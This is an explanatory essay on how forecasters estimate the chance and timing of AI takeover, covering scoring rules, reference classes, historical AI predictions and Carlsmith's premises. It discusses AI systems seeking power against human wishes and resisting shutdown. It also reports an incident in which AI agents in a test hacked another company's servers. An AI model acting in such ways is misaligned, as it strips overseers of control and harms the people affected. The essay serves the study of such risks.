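# How forecasters assess the risk and timing of machine takeover when evidence is scarce

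## What counts as machine takeover, and why evidence about it is scarce

Machine takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. It has never happened, so forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood or timing. They have to use arguments, analogies, scenarios, surveys and forecasting contests.

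In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales sets out the usual case for taking machine takeover seriously. The argument is that some future systems will pursue goals, and that many of these systems will seek money, technology and political influence, which help with almost any goal. The systems may also be numerous and more capable than people in many fields, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals leave room for human welfare. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, and he calls even the detailed versions of the argument far from decisive. Prominent researchers also disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

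### Takeover, extinction and catastrophe

Many of the numbers in this field come from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. From here on, "global catastrophe" has that second meaning.

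An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People also state their "p(doom)", an informal name for their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often without a definition or date.

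Some invented stories show how far these labels can come apart.

| Story | Takeover | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems run every army and government and nobody can remove them; eight billion people live on in comfort | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people in two years; human governments stay in charge | No | Yes | No | No, if civilisation recovers |
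| AI systems try to seize power, kill a billion people within a year, and lose | No | Yes | No | No, if civilisation recovers |
| A war with AI-designed weapons kills everyone, with no AI system in control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disputed cell in the table matters most. Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise in his argument. One premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and another is that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. Other studies define the question so that it excludes a takeover in which eight billion people live comfortably. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people who disagreed about AI for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction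 or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed under $1 trillion a year or the population stayed under one million. A participant who was certain that the first story in the table would happen could therefore have answered zero.

A forecaster's number depends on whether the question asks about takeover or about extinction through takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, offers a guess at the difference. If misaligned AI systems (systems that go flagrantly against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power, it puts the expected share of people who die at around 50% and the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. Someone who accepted that guess and thought takeover 8% likely would put extinction through takeover at 2%. A headline could easily present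 those two figures as a disagreement, even though they express the same belief.

A gradual loss of control is harder to classify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses work by Kulveit and colleagues on how people could hand over one function after another until they can no longer direct resources or influence outcomes. Under the broad definition, this counts as takeover once people object and cannot reverse it. Bales defines takeover more narrowly, as AI systems actively seizing power, and Redwood Research excludes power that the systems acquire through trade with humans if they largely keep their side of the deals. Bales also distinguishes kinds of disempowerment: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what humans do; incapacitation, in which humans lose the ability to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the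 shape of civilisation. People can be disenfranchised and still live comfortably.

The term "loss of control" is even looser. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a distinction between local loss, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general loss, where no human can. During a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, AI agents gained access to the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. This incident is evidence about local loss of control, and is relevant to takeover only when combined with an argument about how local loss might become general.

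### Whether, when, and when AI could

People often confuse three questions: whether AI will ever take over, when it would, and when it will become capable of it. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung separates capability from attempt, because his conclusion requires AI that both can disempower humanity and tries to. A system could have the ability for a century without using it, or try too early and fail. So a forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, does not establish when takeover would happen or how likely it is.

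The participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues show how wide. Half of them were worried about AI. The other half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, that is, people with top records of accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. The two camps agreed almost exactly about capability: the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Then the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The median answers were 2045 for the worried camp and 2450 for the sceptics. (Displacement is not quite takeover either, since people might welcome it.)

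In the same study, a good part of the apparent disagreement over whether AI will do severe harm seems to be about how soon. The two groups' median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Because both the horizon and the outcome changed, we can't attribute all of the convergence to the longer horizon.

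After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens, in this case that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' median (here, specialists in AI) from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. If these figures are taken at face value, the superforecasters placed most of the danger more than thirty years after AGI, while the experts placed most of it before 2100.

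### How forecasters score a probability

A probability for a one-off event is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 expressing how strongly someone expects the event. A single probability is almost never plainly right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, that doesn't make the forecast wrong. Forecasts can be tested when there are many of them.

One test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures this by sorting forecasts into ten bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred. The paper explains that calibration matters because a forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident, and anyone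 who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. The Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) credits to a 1950 paper by Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

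The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best by giving their true belief (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). Someone who believes the probability is p and states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

### Why the score fails for takeover

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If no such extinction happens by then, the lower forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.000014 and the higher one 0.0009. The lower forecast would score better by less than 0.001.

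The same comparison can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed outcome under the lower forecast by its probability under the higher one. The result is 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. A judge who began by thinking the two forecasters equally credible would end up giving about 50.7% credence to the lower forecaster and 49.3% to the higher. To favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, the judge would need about 112 independent, comparable trials (ln 20 / ln 1.027), all without the event. Each trial here covers 78 years of a civilisation's history, and we have only one civilisation to observe.

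If the event happened, it would be much stronger evidence, favoring the 3% forecast over the 0.38% forecast by nearly 8 to 1 (0.03 / 0.0038). But extinction would leave nobody to compare the forecasts, and a takeover that people survived might leave nobody free to act on the result. The Brier score encourages forecasters to report what they believe only if they are scored whether or not the event happens. If they are scored only when it does not happen, the expected penalty shrinks to (1 − p)q², where p is the probability a forecaster believes and q is the probability they report. Forecasters then minimize their expected penalty by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

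A long record on other questions is a poor substitute for the missing trials, because an ordinary record reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% base rate (the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases). A forecaster who answered 50% on the coin tosses and 5% on the rare events would have an overall Brier score of about 0.149. Knowing the answer to every rare-event question would improve that score only to 0.125.

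*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay arguing that governments should not use such numbers, gives a more extreme example. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to establish with 95% confidence which forecaster was better using the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take a hundred million. These figures are so much larger than 112 because only one question in a hundred falls in the range where the forecasters differ, and the gap there is small. Fewer questions would be needed if they were all about rare events, but no one has a record like that.

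There is also the matter of whether skill carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved, meaning that nobody has been able to settle one by comparing it with what happened, and that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. The tournament has given a first check on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes against the same people's views on risk by 2100, and finds correlations close to zero. Knowing who did well on the short questions gives almost no help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. (Thirty-eight questions is not many, and a larger batch resolves in 2030.)

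Forecasts of machine takeover are hard to score, and the information that risk assessment normally relies on is also scarce. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts frontier AI with new medical treatments, where what could go wrong is often well known. It argues that nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events for frontier AI, and that people cannot assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

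### Estimate anyway, or refuse the number

Carlsmith accepts that thinking decades ahead is "famously hard" but holds that "we can do better than brute agnosticism", because people act on beliefs about the future whether or not they write them down. A government that spends nothing on safeguards, for example, is acting as if the risk is small. Waiting for direct evidence is a poor plan when that evidence would be a takeover itself, and a lasting takeover would leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith calls his own estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 highly unstable. It rose from about 5% when he published in April 2021 to above 10% by May 2022.

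*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the opposite view, that a number without evidence misleads. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, it argues, everyone would ask for their evidence rather than defer to the percentage. Estimates of asteroid risk are trustworthy because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For AI, there is neither a comparable set of past events nor a theory to extrapolate with, so forecasters turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. As an example, the essay cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

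The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The essay concedes that concrete evidence may come too late, and it does not object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. It objects to governments restricting people's freedom based on a guess. Carlsmith says his main hope is to lay out the arguments, not to push a specific number. The remaining dispute is over who must justify what. The essay puts the burden on those who want restrictions. A reader commented in reply that if nobody can trust a high estimate, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safe. That seems right, but the reply doesn't provide an estimate of the risk either.

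### What forecasters use instead

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies". All forecasters work with such proxies. Some look for a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects candidate classes but notes that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. The record of old predictions about AI is evidence of how reliable past forecasters were, and so indirect evidence of how much to trust current ones. Other forecasters break takeover into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. Others write out a detailed scenario and look for the point where it stops being believable.

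Surveys and tournaments collect many people's judgements. They measure beliefs about takeover directly, but they provide evidence about takeover itself only to the extent that those people know something about it. The most concrete evidence is the behaviour of existing systems. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues were mostly unpersuaded by theory, but said they would revise their forecasts if evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown without human help.

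## Earlier predictions, base rates and analogies

People have been predicting dates for the arrival of machine intelligence since at least 1950, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasters can use that record to judge how much to trust current predictions. But nearly all of the earlier predictions were about when machines would match human intelligence, and hardly any were about takeover.

According to *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), Alan Turing estimated in 1950 that machines would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Two years later, Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. The statistician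 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine before the end of the twentieth century. He is one of the few early predictors who touched on takeover, since he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

None of those four predictions came true on time, and two later ones are still open. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

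### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous quotations make a poor sample, since people like to repeat the ones that went wrong. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

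Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise finds that people become good at judgements they make repeatedly, with quick feedback on their mistakes, and forecasters get no such feedback on when human-level AI will arrive because it doesn't exist yet. The data seemed to support this expectation. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

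They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that predictors place AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to be saved by it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later revision of the same data by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, supports their finding. If the law held, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

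The finding about experts is no longer supported. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) points out that the published spreadsheet never sorted people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was a possible entry. It appears 62 times, exactly the number of supposed experts. The entry seems to cover both experts who gave a hunch without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

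Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though he warns that the data are very sparse. The differences don't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and that alone could explain the first row. Every group except the last still prefers dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

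AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates, survey averages and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. That left 65 predictions. With Armstrong's conversion method, the median date was 2030 both before and after the cleaning, so about half of the predicted dates are still in the future.

The argument from failed predictions also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with a hypothetical case. Suppose that for thirty years people divide their predictions evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end, most of the failed predictions will be short-range ones, because the long-range ones haven't had time to fail. Failed predictions should therefore look different from the full set even if people's habits never changed, so if the two look alike, habits must have changed.

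Predictions made before and after 2000 place AI about equally far ahead. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the 1970s and got a median of fifty years. (His form seems to have offered nothing between twenty and fifty, so the true median could be lower.) The field as a whole was apparently less optimistic than its most quoted members. AI Impacts found that surveys still give dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people. The way researchers collect these statements can add to the bias toward early dates. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and AI Impacts notes that the dataset includes the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.

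The objection that AI is "always twenty years away" is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster can keep making that prediction without being inconsistent. Someone who believes that AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will always give a median wait of about 23 years. Repeating the prediction is a fault only if forecasters ignore evidence that should have changed it. Some current forecasters do revise their estimates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists the median AGI dates given by one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario: 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He revised them mostly because his team's models changed. These medians imply waits of six to ten years, well short of twenty. Only the arrival of AGI could show whether the revisions improved the forecast.

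### Political forecasts after twenty-five years

Testing whether anyone can forecast decades ahead requires old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and few of these are usable. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes a researcher who learned little from reviewing past long-range forecasting exercises, because the forecasts were vague, the facts needed to check them were hard to find, and few forecasters had given probabilities. The original study, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, lists a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast gave no probability, so we can't tell whether the miss would have surprised the forecaster.

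In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political specialists for the probability that certain changes would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back this up with a test, and another was about which borders would change. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, including eleven such experts. They spent about a minute on each country.

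The experts did well on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other specialists (lower is better). They also beat a rule that always forecast the true frequency of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, where the experts scored 0.097 and everyone else scored 0.092.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, adds a measure of how well people told the cases apart. It is the chance that a country that went nuclear had been given a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Between five-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts' score barely fell, from 0.98 to 0.97, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The experts' average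 25-year forecasts were 71% for Pakistan, 72% for North Korea and 1% for Taiwan, while the non-experts gave 51%, 52% and 7%. Both groups' forecasts for Iran, 52% and 46%, were much too high, unless one thinks that Iran came close.

To explain why expertise helped with nuclear weapons and not borders, the reply takes up a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when causes are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A nuclear programme needs certain materials, skills and motives, which a specialist can list, while borders move for reasons peculiar to each dispute. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, thinks the technical nature of nuclear weapons matters, because even a well-informed newspaper reader will miss key facts.

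The nuclear experts had watched several countries build a bomb and others give up, and they could learn what had made the difference. AI experts have no such cases to learn from, so we can't simply assume they have similar skill, even though machine takeover is also a technical subject. Tetlock and colleagues are modest even about their own result, which they attribute to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

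A question about nuclear war in the 1997 study is a closer parallel to machine takeover. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, so the forecasters had almost no past cases to count. The nuclear experts gave an 11% chance that one would be used in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. None was, so the experts scored better. The researchers calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. For a 100-year period, the two groups gave nearly the same probability (40% and 42%), so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

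Forecasters in the same study gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but most of those who began at 10% or more raised them less than a constant yearly risk would require. If an event has a fixed chance f each year, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Underestimating this growth matters for any forecast of takeover by a distant date. Someone who gives takeover a 1% chance in the next ten years and 2% over the next hundred must believe that the danger will mostly pass after the first decade, because at a constant rate the second figure would be 9.6%.

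### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

Over 25 years, Tetlock's nuclear questions had a base rate of 12%, or 5 changes in 42 cases. The researchers could have made it far smaller by including all the countries, such as Iceland and Fiji, that were never going to build a bomb. A base rate always depends on the reference class, which is the set of cases someone chooses to count. The usual advice to forecasters is to start from the base rate, a step psychologists call the outside view, and then adjust for what is special about the case.

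In 2023, Freitas-Groff used six reference classes to estimate the chance of human extinction from superhuman AI and the share of the resources now available to humans that AI would come to control. He calls this share "takeover", though AI could run a fifth of the economy with everyone's consent while people kept the ability to switch it off.

The table gives his figures for the first fifty years, as weighted averages with the range in brackets.

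| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (near 0 to 50%) |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.005% (0 to 0.056%) | not estimated |
| Governments and companies | not estimated | 20% (4.7% to 50%) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 14% (1.3% to 18%) |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3% to 69.3%) |
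| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% (near 0 to 58.5%) | not estimated |

(An average can't lie below the range it summarises, so there must be a slip in the control figure for AI systems.)

**Species.** The most common analogy is that humans became cleverer than other animals, and many of those animals died out. The arguments that AI would seek resources are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to animals too. But animals died out through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with AI. The base rate also depends heavily on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals vanished after humans arrived. If humans are the only intelligent species, the rate is 50%. If all eight great apes count, it is 6.25%, since the other seven wiped out nothing. If all 450 or so primates count, it is 0.11%. Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff cites, points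 out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

**Other threats.** Comparing AI with other possible causes of extinction, such as asteroids, supernovas and engineered pathogens, gives by far the lowest estimates of risk. Forecasters make this comparison because the case for extinction by AI rests mostly on argument, which puts AI among the other things that people have argued could kill everyone. Killing every human is also hard, whatever the cause. But an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might be trying to do it. A long record without natural extinction may also make the world seem safer than it is, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

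Governments and companies can do things that no individual can, which makes them a sort of existing superhuman intelligence. By this analogy, their share of spending, jobs or assets suggests how much AI might control. However, it is hard to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to the people in it, and organisations may be much less capable than a superhuman AI.

**Inventions.** This is the most obvious category for superhuman AI. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a rule for estimating a rate from zero cases, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. With 81 inventions the result is 0.61%, his lowest figure. With only seven it would be about 6%. The number of threatening inventions in history depends on how finely one divides them and on which ones would have seemed threatening at the time.

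The two remaining reference classes, AI incidents and product recalls, are weaker. Freitas-Groff has to assume a statistical distribution for the deaths to extrapolate from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people, and he calls the result tenuous and a poor fit. There is good data on product recalls, but a recalled car has little in common with a machine that pursues the wrong goals.

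Freitas-Groff's average for the chance of extinction by 2070 is 4% or 0.03%, depending on the method of averaging. The higher figure is an ordinary weighted mean, and the lower is a geometric mean of the odds, which very small values pull down. The two figures differ more than a hundredfold even though they use the same classes and weights. For control of resources, the averages are 16% and 26%. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough. He gives most weight to the species class, so a reader who finds that analogy unconvincing should expect much lower figures for extinction.

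### Counting the years without AGI

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar idea to estimate when AGI would arrive. Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, describes the set-up in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The task is to work out what someone should expect if they went into isolation when AI research began and have since received only a yearly report on how much effort has gone into it and whether it has succeeded.

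The method extends an old puzzle about how confident to be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. Let f be the chance of success you would have given to the first year of trying. After n failed years, the chance in the next year is

1/(n + 1/f).

Each failure lowers the chance, because it suggests that the problem is hard. A small f has the same effect as adding many imaginary failures to the real ones. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together and subtracting the result from one gives the chance of success within ten years, 10/(n + 9 + 1/f).

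Researchers usually date the field from 1956, so n is now about 70. The values of f below are illustrative, and the results are not Davidson's own estimates. The last column shows what the ten-year chance would have been when the field began.

| First-year chance f | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Ten-year chance at the start (n = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
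| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Seventy years of failure lower the ten-year chance in the first row from 9.2% to 5.6% and barely change the last row. Changing f from 1/100 to 1/1000 cuts the ten-year chance sixfold. The estimate therefore depends mostly on f, which the record of failures can't determine. A forecaster has to choose f by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

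Davidson's best guesses, as Karnofsky reports them, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with ranges of 1 to 18%, 3 to 25% and 5 to 35%. He measured effort by calendar years, but also by researchers' time and computing power. Those two have grown quickly, so the coming decades contain a large part of the total effort. The starting date therefore matters less than one might think, because most of the work would be recent even if humanity had been trying for 10,000 years.

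The method gives a good answer to the complaint that people have tried for decades and failed. A few decades of failure is weak evidence that attempts in the next few will fail too. But by design, the method excludes what AI systems can do, and a forecaster who has watched them since 2021 has much information that the person in isolation lacks.

### The objection that AI is unlike anything before it

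*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all estimates of this kind. The paper grants that no event has a single correct reference class and that uniqueness is a matter of degree. For a car insurer, switching from one reasonable set of past drivers to another might change the estimate by 20%, which the business can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. The paper considers the choice much harder still for extinction by AI. It argues that the industrial revolution and the extinction of mammoths provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

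Freitas-Groff replies that a judgement made without reference classes still has a starting point. A person who says "unlikely, perhaps 1%" has picked a number that felt right for things they consider unlikely, and other people can't inspect that choice. Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. He accepts that this happens but thinks some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or a low number. The critics' own comparison with an alien landing supports him, because it also places forecasts of AI doom in a reference class, alarming claims made without evidence.

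So comparison seems unavoidable, but that doesn't make the resulting numbers accurate, and the critics have the stronger argument on that point. A method that gives anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on defensible choices, has not measured the risk. Reference classes are more useful for testing extreme positions. Most of them don't support the view that extinction is more likely than not, and several give figures far too high to justify dismissing the risk as absurd. Someone who holds either extreme view needs an explicit argument that AI is special.

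### Who has to prove what

When people call a claim about AI "too wild", Karnofsky thinks they usually mean that some simple way of looking at it makes it very improbable. A founder who says her start-up will be the next Google may have good answers to every question, but very few of the millions of start-ups become anything like Google, so she has to explain what makes hers different. On this view, the burden of proof grows with the gap between the claim and the base rate.

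Holden Karnofsky gives AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures for AGI, which can serve as the base rate, are much lower, at 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. Moving from Davidson's figures to Karnofsky's raises the odds nearly sevenfold for 2060 and eightfold for 2100. The eightfold rise would take evidence that is eight times as likely if such AI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't, which is a substantial but fairly ordinary requirement.

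A different base rate makes the burden of proof much heavier. Karnofsky also gives a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because of what such AI would lead to. Only one of history's many centuries can be the most important, so the starting probability is low. He argues for raising it to about 1 in 1,000, partly because a civilisation able to spread through the galaxy will probably start doing so in a century fairly close to ours. The odds must still rise by a factor of roughly 180 to 430. He thinks the present is strange enough to close that gap, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The claim about the century is bolder than the claim about AI, so it should meet a higher standard. But much of the disagreement over whether AI forecasts are extraordinary comes from people judging them by different standards.

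He also considers the charge that AI forecasters have cried wolf for decades. Relying on an Open Philanthropy review of the history, he answers that the real excess lasted from 1956 to about 1973, and that few experts talked of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect for some time after that. The boom of the early 1980s was about commercial software for narrow tasks. One early wave of over-optimism is a reason for care, but it can't justify marking down every later forecast. (Karnofsky discloses that his own foundation produced this review, along with Davidson's report and the growth studies he relies on.)

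The critics who put the burden on anyone wanting to restrict AI are asking how much evidence a government needs before limiting people's freedom, while Karnofsky is asking how much a person needs before believing something. Someone could consistently accept his 10% chance of powerful AI by 2036 and still think that a law requires more evidence. His base rates also cover only the arrival of powerful AI. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. He offers no base rate for that outcome, which includes a world run by digital people as well as one run by misaligned AI.

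## Arguments broken into steps with probabilities

Takeover would require several things to happen in turn, so forecasters can list them, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps the rule is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B). The method doesn't require a reference class, and it lets two people see exactly where they disagree. However, there is disagreement about whether multiplying gives a trustworthy total.

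### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers can expect to live until then. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans succeed.

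| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
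| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises together describe a machine takeover, so Carlsmith's original figure for takeover was 5.4%.

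He gives the least argument for his timelines figure, which draws on his own view of AI progress and on work by colleagues at Open Philanthropy. He invites readers to substitute their own figure. On incentives, he expects planning and an understanding of power to be useful in many jobs that people want done, and thinks these abilities might also appear without anyone intending them as systems become more sophisticated. He assigns the remaining 20% mostly to a world in which collections of narrow systems do those jobs instead.

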